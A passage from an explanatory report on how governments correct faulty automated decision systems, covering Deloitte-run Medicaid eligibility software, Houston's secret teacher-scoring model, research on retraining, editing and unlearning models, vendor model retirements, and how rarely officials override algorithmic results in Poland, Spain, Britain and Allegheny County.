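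States also get little benefit from each other's repairs. Deloitte built Tennessee's system partly from components of Georgia's, but the firm handles problems state by state. Smith said that because the systems are custom-built, a request from one state "likely has absolutely nothing to do with another state". But when bidding for work in Michigan, Deloitte cited its work on similar systems in 31 other states as an advantage. Both statements could be true if Deloitte's staff use their experience from one state in another, even though the code differs. Still, when Deloitte corrects a rule in Georgia, officials in Tennessee cannot assume it has checked their system for the same fault.

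### Repairing the software and the old cases separately

Georgia's system also handles food aid and cash assistance. If a household has received too much, the system recovers the money by reducing later payments, and federal rules limit how much it can take from food aid. On 29 April 2022, officials identified a defect that made the system calculate some of these reductions wrongly or start them on the wrong date. Some families lost their entire benefit. According to an early report, the defect might have affected more than 25,000 cases.

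Georgia released a fix over the weekend of 17 February 2024. The fix did not correct all the existing cases, so the state needed a formal change request to run a one-time automated mass update on them. The target date was 1 March, by which time nearly two years had passed.

Georgia's own documents list this fault as defect 21068. Deloitte says it repairs defects without a change request, but Georgia still needed one to finish dealing with this defect. The contractor's duty to repair the software therefore does not necessarily include undoing the effects the software has already had on people.

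### Workarounds

While caseworkers wait for a repair, they use workarounds, which are manual steps that get a case through the system despite the fault. A worker might enter the facts in a different order or approve coverage by hand. KFF Health News obtained records showing that Texas had 45 active workarounds in 2023. Many were supposed to be temporary, but one was nearly 14 years old.

In its $295 million contract with Texas, Deloitte wrote that "there is a real need" for workarounds, because they let operations continue "without affecting client benefits". It also said that reducing the number of workarounds was one of its top priorities. A workaround protects people if staff apply it every time, but caseworkers have to recognise each affected case and remember what to do. A spokesperson for the Texas agency said that complicated workarounds can slow decisions. Workarounds also make a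 permanent repair seem less urgent, since officials can put off fixing a fault that staff are already managing by hand.

Manual corrections did not catch every error in Texas. Chang and Liss cite a July 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, which found that system errors there had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid. Those removed included some women entitled to coverage after giving birth.

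Florida also relied on its staff, who "manually corrected cases until necessary system updates were in place", according to a spokesperson. Mandi Rokx had a three-month-old baby when the state told her that both of them would lose coverage on 31 May 2024. Deloitte had reportedly fixed the postpartum fault by that date, and the letter said that Rokx had not completed her renewal, so something else may have gone wrong in her case. She got her coverage back after contacting the Florida Health Justice Project, a legal aid group. Its lawyers say they can often restore an eligible person's coverage by contacting the state agency's top lawyer directly, but few Floridians know this.

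The obstacle for Likens and Rokx was finding someone with the authority and time to look at their case. A state employee could restore their coverage without changing any software. But this helps only people who notice the error, complain and reach the right official. The system still applies the faulty condition to everyone else who meets it. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, said that until there is a fix or a workaround, "you will continue to have the harm over and ...".

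Nobody outside the Florida government knows how many mothers wrongly lost coverage. The plaintiffs cited a state estimate that 19,802 women had been removed from pregnancy coverage by March 2024, but some of them may no longer have qualified. If officials don't know whom a fault has affected, they cannot correct all the cases by hand.

### How Michigan lost the knowledge to run its own system

Deloitte has worked on Bridges, Michigan's eligibility system, since 2006. In 2010 the state's auditors found that Michigan could not run Bridges on its own, because "the contractor did not transfer knowledge and skills" to its staff. They also blamed state agencies for managing the project badly. The original contract was worth about $70 million, and the auditors attributed a $50 million increase to these failures.

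A state can lose this knowledge without anyone deciding that it should. The contractor's programmers write the system, and by repairing it they learn which rules depend on each other. State employees describe what they want and test the result, so they learn much less about how the code works. Each contract gives the contractor more experience, which becomes a reason to hire it again. Deloitte wrote in a bid that it "understands Bridges" and that its history in Michigan made it "the ideal vendor".

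Michigan now says it is "fully capable of operating and maintaining Bridges independently", according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (July 2026). The state may well have learned a lot since 2010, but its latest contract with Deloitte, worth $197.4 million, runs until 2030, and it recently asked the firm to make an important change. Its claim would be more convincing if state employees designed, tested and released a significant repair without the contractor.

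In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health providers told a Michigan official that the state's Bridges system was automatically enrolling some people with disabilities in Plan First, which covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. The state sent Deloitte a change request, and by January 2025 Bridges checked every other kind of coverage before approving Plan First. The change took about four months, so a change request does not have to take years. Michigan said it made the change to address advocates' concerns and "not to correct system errors".

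Marie Noon has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day. She qualified for Freedom to Work, a Medicaid programme for disabled people with jobs, which should have counted only half of her earnings. In September 2025, the state refused her application, saying that she was not disabled and earned too much. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes that Bridges used the wrong income formula because it failed to identify Noon as disabled, even though the state already had the information. Noon paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January 2026.

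When Noon called for help, state workers "didn't know anything about" Freedom to Work, which is another kind of lost expertise. A caseworker who does not know a programme exists cannot notice when the software wrongly excludes someone from it, so errors may go unreported and nobody will request a repair.

Deloitte said it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities", and Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. Kolosova's organisation hears of perhaps two or three Freedom to Work refusals a month. These reports justify an investigation, but they do not show how common the fault is or that the software caused every refusal. Kolosova said she had been unable to get a meeting with state officials to find out what went wrong.

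### New work requirements and the Senate inquiry

The demand for changes has grown since President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in July 2025. By 1 January 2027, states must generally require many adults on Medicaid to show that they work or do something similar for 80 hours a month. Programmers have to add this requirement and its exemptions to systems that already make mistakes. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*, published in March 2026, put the cost in five states at at least $45.6 million.

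| State | Contractor | Estimated or actual cost of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | About $20.3 million |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | Nearly $6 million for Medicaid and $4.2 million for food aid |
| Vermont | Optum | About $1.8 million |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million for the first changes |

Iowa had already planned its own work requirements, and in March 2025 Accenture estimated that adding them would cost up to $7 million. The estimate nearly tripled by July because the federal law required further changes.

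Kentucky approved its first changes on an "emergency" basis, and some of the changes to food aid took effect almost immediately. A state can evidently speed up its approvals when Congress sets a deadline, although this work was different from the repair that followed Likens's case, so the two timetables are not strictly comparable. People waiting for an ordinary repair may have to wait longer when that happens. A Vermont official said the law had forced the state "to essentially drop everything else we were doing".

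On 10 October 2025, four senators wrote to Deloitte and three other contractors to ask how the companies update systems after someone finds an error, and what penalties states can impose for wrongly ending coverage, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Wyden, Sanders, Warnock Probe Medicaid Contractors* (2025). Liss and Pradhan's *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (2026) reports that three of the senators, all Democrats, called for tougher federal standards a year later.

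The senators want contractors to make repairs at no added cost to states and to pay penalties when system failures wrongly remove people from coverage, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026). They also want regular reports on errors and public access to the contracts. None of the five companies they examined had supplied the requested contracts. Deloitte told the senators that its payments do not depend on how many people lose coverage, and that government officials make the eligibility decisions. That response does not address the complaint that the firm can earn more when its systems need changing.

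Free repairs would help only if the contract also defined "error". Kentucky called its fault a limitation, Michigan said its change did not correct an error, and Deloitte's witness denied that Florida's postpartum problem was a defect. If only "errors" had to be repaired for free, a contractor could have argued in each case that the state still had to pay.

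## Why correcting one error can mean rerunning or retraining a model

In a Medicaid eligibility system, a programmer can in principle correct the rule for new mothers without changing anyone else's results. Some models do not allow this, because they calculate each person's result partly from other people's data. The Houston, Texas, school district rated its teachers with one of these models and told them that correcting a single score might change every other teacher's report.

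### Houston's teacher scores

The Houston school district had about 13,000 teachers and paid the software company SAS roughly $500,000 a year, according to Amrein-Beardsley and Collins's *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System in the Houston Independent School District* (2012). SAS's model, EVAAS, compared how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests with the average improvement of Texas students in the same grade or course. This statistical model counts as a learned model because its parameters were estimated from test data.

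In spring 2011, the district did not renew the contracts of 221 teachers. Some of the nonrenewal letters cited poor scores. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins asked the district how many did, but it did not respond. A union official put the number above 100.

The scores soon became more important. They made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, according to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. In 2012 the district made a low score a ground for not renewing a contract and aimed for at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave. The share who left rose only from about 20% in 2011–12 to 25% in 2013–14.

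SAS treated its software and method as trade secrets and would not reveal them even to the district. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. An expert witness for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher.

The district's list of frequently asked questions included "Why can't my value-added analysis be recalculated?" The district answered that a new analysis could happen only "at the system level". To change the information for one teacher, it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could change everyone else's reports.

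### The court's decision and the settlement

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The district asked the court to end the case without a trial, but on 4 May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith refused to do so for one claim, procedural due process. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away someone's property, and for most of these teachers that included their job for the length of the contract. The judge found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

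The judge relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers who had failed drug tests. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested again. The Houston teachers' scores also depended on each other, which the judge called "house-of-cards fragility", so a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to check one.

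The judge thought SAS could keep its secrets. The judge wrote that when a public body makes such important decisions with a secret algorithm and people cannot get a fair procedure, the remedy is to strike down the policy. The district could therefore comply by no longer dismissing people because of the model's results, which required no access to the model.

The teachers lost their other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching. The judge wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling was therefore about whether a teacher could check the calculation, and EVAAS could have failed that test even if it measured teaching well. The due process claim was left for trial, and the court never made a final finding that the district had violated the Constitution.

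The two sides settled that October, so there was no trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge, according to the AFT's statement, *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel on teacher appraisal. The announced terms did not include recalculating anyone's old score. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not hired a replacement, as Loewus reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (2017).

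### How one correction changes other people's scores

An invented example, much simpler than SAS's method, shows how this can happen. Four teachers' classes gain 2, 4, 6 and 8 points on a test. The average gain is 5, and each teacher's score is the class's gain minus that average. A teacher who scores −2 or lower fails.

Someone then discovers that the first class really gained 6 points. The average rises to 6, and every score has to change.

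| Teacher | Gain as first recorded | Score (average 5) | Corrected gain | Score (average 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 (fails) | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 4 | −2 (fails) |
| C | 6 | +1 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 8 | +3 | 8 | +2 |

Teacher B now fails, although nothing about B's class has changed. B's original score was too high because the formula compared B with an average that was too low. If the district corrects only A's record, B keeps a pass that the formula no longer supports, but if it reruns the formula for everyone, B may lose a job because of a clerical error in another classroom.

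The effect would usually be much smaller in a real district. With 1,000 classes, the same correction would raise the average by only 0.004 points. But Houston calculated scores to two decimal places and sorted teachers into categories with fixed boundaries. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, yet only the lower score put a teacher in the lowest category. A rerun might have left almost every rating unchanged, but the district would have had to pay for one to find out whose would change.

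SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024) describes a different model, for the whole of Texas, in which the scores are also connected. The model first predicts each student's result from earlier tests, using weights estimated from the data of all students with enough test results, so one wrong result can slightly change the weights used for everyone. It then estimates how far each teacher's students differ from their predictions, after allowing for factors such as whether a school is rural. SAS also sets the average teacher's effect to zero each year, so about half of teachers fall below zero however well they all teach.

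The district in the example could avoid the problem by adjusting A's score after the model has run, keeping the old average of 5 and giving A a score of +1. A would then score slightly higher than under a full rerun, and B would keep the pass. That may well be the fairest choice if people have already relied on their ratings.

### Why no single parameter holds a rule

In the example, the error was in one of the records and the formula was correct. It can be harder to correct a model that has learned the wrong thing from its training data. If a government's recruitment model marks down people who have taken time out of work, there may be no written rule to delete. Even if the model's designers remove career breaks from the data, the model can still mark down many of the same people based on related facts, such as their age and the length of their last job.

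Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have billions of weights (the numbers a model learns during training). Each answer depends on a great many of them, and changing a weight to correct one answer can affect others.

Even when a model is small enough to read in full, there can be no particular weight that an official could identify as the rule. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi, which combines 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate whether they will reoffend. Staff and judges consider the result in decisions such as parole. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of more than 17,500 releases to build alternatives that add up points, and ended up with 78 models of similar accuracy. The points for each fact varied widely between models, but two models picked at random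 agreed about a random person 91% of the time. An official who found that one model gave many points for, say, a low level of education could not assume that removing them would change the results much.

### Retraining

Retraining sets a model's parameters again from data, which may include corrections. This need not take much computing for a small model. Singh and Castillo, for example, allowed four hours for each of their initial training runs. Getting reliable data is harder. RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years, so officials cannot confirm until 2024 that a person released in 2019 did not return. A return also does not count if the crime came before the first sentence. For large language models, the obstacle is computing, and retraining one from scratch is typically impractical, according to *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026).

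Retraining can also change results that nobody wanted to correct. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to interpret medical images such as X-rays and ultrasound scans. For each combination of image type and model design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random numbers used to start part of the training. In the most stable combination, 1.2% of images got a diagnosis that depended on which of the 50 models was used, compared with 50% in the least stable, which used breast ultrasound images. Yet in the main experiments, only two models were statistically distinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group.

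If a hospital retrains its model and accuracy stays about the same, it might not notice that some patients now receive a different diagnosis. Engineers call such changes "churn" when they don't improve accuracy, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026). To detect churn, an agency has to run the old and new models on the same cases and compare the results person by person.

The Catalan models were more stable. All 78 were roughly equally accurate, and they agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. Most of the remaining 30% or so were close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Singh and Castillo think the models may have been more stable partly because they all had to follow certain rules, for example that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's risk score. A government can apparently limit churn by deciding in advance what a model may not do.

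*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes using this kind of disagreement between models to judge how reliable a prediction is for a particular person. An agency could do this before it retrains, and have officials review the cases of people whose results depend on which version of the model it uses.

### Fine-tuning and model editing

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, such as 500 case files with the correct results. It costs far less than retraining from scratch, but the examples only teach the model how to handle similar cases. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can slightly change the model's other answers, and that these changes may accumulate over many corrections.

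Model editing is meant to be more precise. In the best-known approach, engineers find the weights most closely associated with a fact and alter them so that the model gives a new answer. Suppose a government raises the savings limit for a benefit from £16,000 to £18,000. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, use four tests of an edit, which would work like this:

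- Reliability: the model gives the new limit when asked.
- Generalisation: it also does so when someone words the question differently.
- Locality: its answers about other subjects stay the same.
- Portability: it can work out that a person with £17,000 is now within the limit.

Most of the editing methods tested failed when they made many edits in a row. In one model built for step-by-step reasoning, a well-known method, ROME, produced the new answer 36% of the time after a single edit but only 1% after the full series. A newer method, AlphaEdit, produced it 46% of the time after the full series and did little damage to the model's mathematical reasoning. But it scored under 8% on portability, so the model usually could not apply the new fact. The most successful method looked up the corrected text and gave it to the model with the question, without changing the model's weights. It produced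 the new answer 90% of the time, but it makes each answer slower.

Ren and colleagues explain the damage with some geometry. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with thousands of directions. Across many texts, the points vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The authors divide the shift that an edit causes in a given direction by the normal variation in that direction:

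relative change = size of the shift ÷ normal variation

A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the normal variation in a direction where points usually vary by 10, but ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.01. If 100 edits all push the same way, the distortion can become 100 times as large. For ROME and some other methods, larger distortions went together with worse results, but for AlphaEdit there was no clear relationship. The theory is a hypothesis, and it does not assume that the directions with little variation matter for what the model can do.

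*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the strongest directions in its weights. Protecting these directions largely preserved the model's abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that some editing methods damage a model's understanding of language within a few hundred edits, while others preserve it after 10,000. In *ManiEdit* (2026), three older methods ruined a model within 500 edits, but the new method kept its accuracy within one or two percentage points on three language tasks.

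Repeated editing therefore no longer has to ruin a model. But the tasks in these last two papers include judging whether a film review is positive, which is very different from deciding who gets a benefit. Average accuracy can also hide changes that matter to individuals. On one of *ManiEdit*'s tasks, recognising paraphrases, accuracy was 76.5% both before and after the edits. The model could still have started getting some sentence pairs wrong and an equal number of others right. With benefit claims, that would mean correcting some people's decisions while introducing errors into other people's.

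*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), which tested models that write software, also found that corrections stored outside the weights did best. After a series of corrections, models corrected by one form of fine-tuning solved 33% to 40% of unrelated programming tasks within five attempts, while models corrected by a method that stores corrections separately solved 81% to 95%.

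### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training material without retraining the whole model. An agency might want this if a court ruled that it had unlawfully collected some of the records used to train the model.

Su and colleagues used three methods to make two language models unlearn sets of 50 Wikipedia passages. On average, the damage was greatest for those passages, smaller for other passages on the same subject, and smallest for unrelated ones. They also tested one combination of model and method with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the material the model was supposed to unlearn, by 3.6 points on related material and by 2.9 points on unrelated material. The model still answered 52% of the questions about the "forgotten" passages correctly, so it kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. The other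 two methods did less damage to other material, but they also had a weaker effect on the passages to be unlearned.

It is also difficult to prove that a model has permanently lost what it unlearned. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can bring back unlearned material. It adds that most experiments have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing the model alone cannot establish that material has gone from a whole system, because a copy may remain in a connected database or return with a later update.

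Even successful unlearning would not show what the right decision was in any past case. If a model refused someone a visa partly because of unlawful records, an official would still have to decide the application again.

### What staff can alter at each level of access

Which of these methods an agency can use depends on what the vendor lets it have.

| What the agency has | What its staff can alter | What remains out of reach |
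|---|---|---|
| Source code and training data | The data, the design of the model and, by retraining, all of its parameters | Nothing in the model itself, if they have the skills and computing power |
| The weights | The existing weights, through fine-tuning, editing or unlearning | Retraining the original model on corrected data |
| Fine-tuning run by the vendor | The examples from which the vendor's system adjusts the model | Direct changes to particular weights |
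| Instructions only | The wording of the instructions and the documents sent with each case | Any change to the weights |

Houston's school district could only correct the records it sent to SAS and pay for another run.

Full access to a model helps an agency little if it has no staff who can use it, as Michigan found with its Medicaid system. An agency that has only the model's weights can still do a lot, including keeping a copy of the exact version it used. But if the fault comes from bad training data the agency has never seen, its staff can only try to counteract the effects.

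Vendors can withdraw access to the fine-tuning they run. OpenAI has been closing its self-service fine-tuning in stages, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Existing fine-tuned versions will work until OpenAI shuts down the models they are based on. An agency that used fine-tuning to correct a fault will then have to correct it again in another model if that model has the same fault. Microsoft, which also sells access to these models, retires fine-tuned versions in two phases, first for training and then for deployment, so an agency may for a time be able to run its own version but not improve it.

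Staff who can change only the instructions can do more than the table might suggest. If a model keeps counting income before tax, they can tell it to use income after tax and attach the current rules. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that supplying the right text can correct a fact more reliably than changing the weights. But the model receives the new instruction with every case, so the change can also alter results that were already right. Staff need to compare results before and after, as they would with a retrained model.

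### Past results after a hosted model changes

An agency may need to rerun an old case to find out what went wrong. By then, the vendor of a hosted model may have withdrawn the version that produced the result.

Suppose an agency used OpenAI's GPT-5 to score grant applications in October 2026, and a rejected applicant goes to court. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the model's version date. If a judge asks after the shutdown whether the applicant's address affected the score, the agency can test only a newer model. Finding that the address doesn't affect the newer model's score would not be evidence that it didn't affect GPT-5's.

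OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance problems require faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI's list shows three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Six months may be enough to move a service to another model, but appeals and court cases often take longer.

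Government customers do not necessarily get more time. Microsoft says it generally retires a model version in its US government cloud service 18 months after the version's commercial launch, so an agency that receives it later has less than 18 months to use it. Microsoft also says the service typically carries only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. An agency that wants to compare the two versions on its past cases has to do so during the overlap.

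Once a model version is retired, requests to it fail, which makes it obvious that the model is gone. Under some types of contract, Microsoft instead moves customers to a newer version automatically, on a schedule it publishes in advance. The software then keeps returning results, and an official who reruns an old case without checking the version may think the original model now gives a different result.

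A vendor can also keep a model that its customers can no longer use normally. Requests to retired models fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has committed to preserving model weights, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This commitment does not by itself give an agency the right to rerun an old case.

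Even while a version is available, the same request may not produce the same answer twice, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The agency may also have changed its instructions or the documents it supplies. It can reduce these problems by saving every request and result, along with the model version and settings. That record shows what the model produced about the applicant, but not what it would have produced for someone with the same application and a different address. To test that, the agency must be able to run the old model. OpenAI can sometimes provide dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model, but an agency that wants to be sure of access needs a contractual right to keep the version it used.

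## Why officials seldom use the overrides they have

An agency that cannot repair or rerun a model may still be able to disregard it in a particular case. Job centre staff in Poland, police officers in Spain and immigration officials in Britain have all had the power to set aside a computer's result. In Poland and Spain, they did so in at most about one case in twenty.

### Override rates in three countries

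From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a rule-based system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A caseworker interviewed each person and picked standard answers to 16 questions. The software added eight facts from its records, such as age and education, then converted the answers into points and proposed a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them.

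Caseworkers could accept the proposed profile or choose another. Early statistics suggested that they chose another in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) put the share below 4%.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer enters the answers to a set of questions, and a simple formula turns them into a risk level, giving more weight to answers that research has linked to repeat violence. Women at the lowest levels get an occasional discreet check, while those at the highest get an alarm button. Officers can raise the level by hand if they see a greater danger.

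Spanish police officers kept the risk level assigned by the VioGén algorithm in 95% of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. In 2024, The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* reported that officials were still giving a figure of about 95%. Either officers' behaviour had hardly changed in a decade or the officials were repeating an old number. Spain announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, so the figure may not describe how officers use it now.

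The British Home Office's tool, IPIC, is also rule-based. It searches immigration records and recommends the next step in a person's case, such as deportation or a change to bail conditions. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Privacy International, a campaign group, reported in October 2024 that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, but this doesn't show how often officials reject them. Lawyers supporting a complaint about the tool said that officials sometimes accepted its recommendations without recording any reasons, in which case nobody reading the file later can tell whether the official considered the case or just clicked "accept".

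### What a low override rate can and cannot show

If a model is usually right, officials should seldom override it. Suppose a model gets 970 of 1,000 cases right, and two officials are each assigned to review all of them. Both override 30 results, but one studies every file and overrides exactly the 30 that are wrong, while the other reads nothing and picks 30 at random.

| | Careful official | Official who picks at random |
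|---|---|---|
| Results overridden | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Wrong results corrected, out of 30 | 30 | About 1 |
| Right results spoiled, out of 970 | 0 | About 29 |

If two groups of staff both override 3% of the model's results, the rate alone doesn't show which group is checking them properly. To find out, the agency needs a set of cases in which it knows the model was wrong, and has to compare how often each group overrides those results with how often it overrides correct ones.

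People have mostly argued about VioGén without making that comparison. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the audit group Eticas, argues that because officers keep 95% of the results, the decision is effectively left to an algorithm. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist long in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers experienced with the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgements. Either view could be right, because a 95% acceptance rate is consistent with both blind deference and well-founded trust.

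The women's later outcomes don't settle the matter either. About 14% of women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those rated negligible, according to Spanish figures in The New York Times. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two ratings. These are grave failures of protection, but some women rated low or negligible risk will be attacked even if the ratings are accurate on average. It would be more useful to know how many of the 55 files contained signs of danger that an officer could have acted on.

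Official override rates can also understate how often officials disagree with the software. Polish caseworkers sometimes chose the answers that would produce the profile they wanted, then accepted that profile when the software proposed it, so the statistics would have shown no override. Australia's aged care assessors have the same incentive to choose answers this way.

### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

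Allegheny County in Pennsylvania accidentally created the kind of test that Spain lacks. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 from a machine-learning model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The model uses past records to predict whether the county will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

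For a time, some of the scores were wrong, largely because database queries returned zeros instead of the real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores screeners saw and the decisions they made. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because screeners had no choice about those.

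Screeners overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, and 43% of the wrong ones, by choosing not to investigate. They did better when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest.

The true scores came from the same model, so screeners who agreed with them were not necessarily right. But the county also sent a social worker to each family under investigation to decide whether it needed services. In that range of scores, more than half of the investigated families with understated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others. The screeners had apparently recognised families in difficulty despite their understated scores.

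Screeners were worse at recognising families that the model had overrated. Except at the very top of the scale, an inflated score made little difference to how often they investigated. They still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, since the score was only one consideration. The study was also retrospective and many of the errors were small, so it can't show how screeners would cope with a model that was badly wrong most of the time.

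The screeners took some account of the tool. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%.

A later study of the same tool, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if they had followed the algorithm alone. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%, and the screeners reduced it to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. The two results are compatible because the first compares screeners' decisions with the algorithm's, while the second compares the county before and after it adopted the tool.

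### Why staff accept results they doubt

The best-known explanation for low override rates is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer even when available information shows it is wrong. Psychologists have documented it among pilots, for example. But people can also have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful system after seeing it make mistakes.

Officials do not always trust a computer more than a person. In an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. The decision was hypothetical, however, and the participants may have been unusually wary because the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

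In a 2016 government survey of 327 Polish job centres, reported in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), 80.1% wanted the profiling rules changed and 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct support better. Trust in the software therefore seems less likely to explain the low override rate. But 87.8% also objected to the list of help available under each profile, which is a different complaint. A caseworker could agree that someone belonged in profile III and still think that profile offered too little.

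*How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the Polish system, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the conditions in which staff work. One of these is time. According to AlgorithmWatch, Polish caseworkers mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail. In a text published by the AI Incident Database, Eticas similarly claimed that Spanish officers raised risk levels even less often when they felt overworked. Spain's interior ministry told elDiario.es that Eticas's report lacked rigour because it relied on only 31 interviews, against more than five million risk assessments since 2007. That is a fair criticism of the sample, which Eticas admitted was not representative. But the ministry had also refused Eticas access to VioGén's databases, which could have shown whether busier police stations override less.

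Accepting the computer's decision is easier when only disagreement requires paperwork. Polish caseworkers and British immigration officials had to justify a decision only if it differed from the computer's. An agency could still collect these useful explanations without favouring acceptance by asking for a short reason in both cases, perhaps for a random sample of acceptances. Extra steps do not always prevent overrides, though. Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, even though each override required a supervisor's approval.

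Fear of blame also discourages overrides, and a shorter form would not solve that. Polish staff worried about what their supervisors would do if someone later questioned an override. Officials who accept a bad result can say that the system recommended it, but they have no such excuse if they override a result and turn out to be wrong. Accepting a doubtful result can therefore be safer for the official even when it is worse for the applicant.

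Finally, staff may know too little to disagree. The Polish ministry kept its scoring formula secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their results, until a court ruled that the formula was public information. The ministry had also tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, although by law help was supposed to suit each person's needs. A caseworker judging whether profile III suited someone had no way of knowing that the cut-off partly reflected a quota.

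Allegheny's screeners did not get an explanation of the score either, but they knew what the caller had told them and could check the county's own records, which still showed the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, but they don't know whether people hired later would do as well. They are also unsure whether an explanation would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the original records.

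Sometimes the agency itself lacks the information its staff would need. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 forms in which vendors had described their AI systems to American local governments. The answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that officials needed to assess a system. The person affected may not be able to help either, because people can't point out errors in a recommendation they don't know about. Schwarzmann (2024), in *The Computer Says So*, wrote from experience as a lawyer for migrants that no client had ever been notified that the Home Office had used such a tool.

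### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

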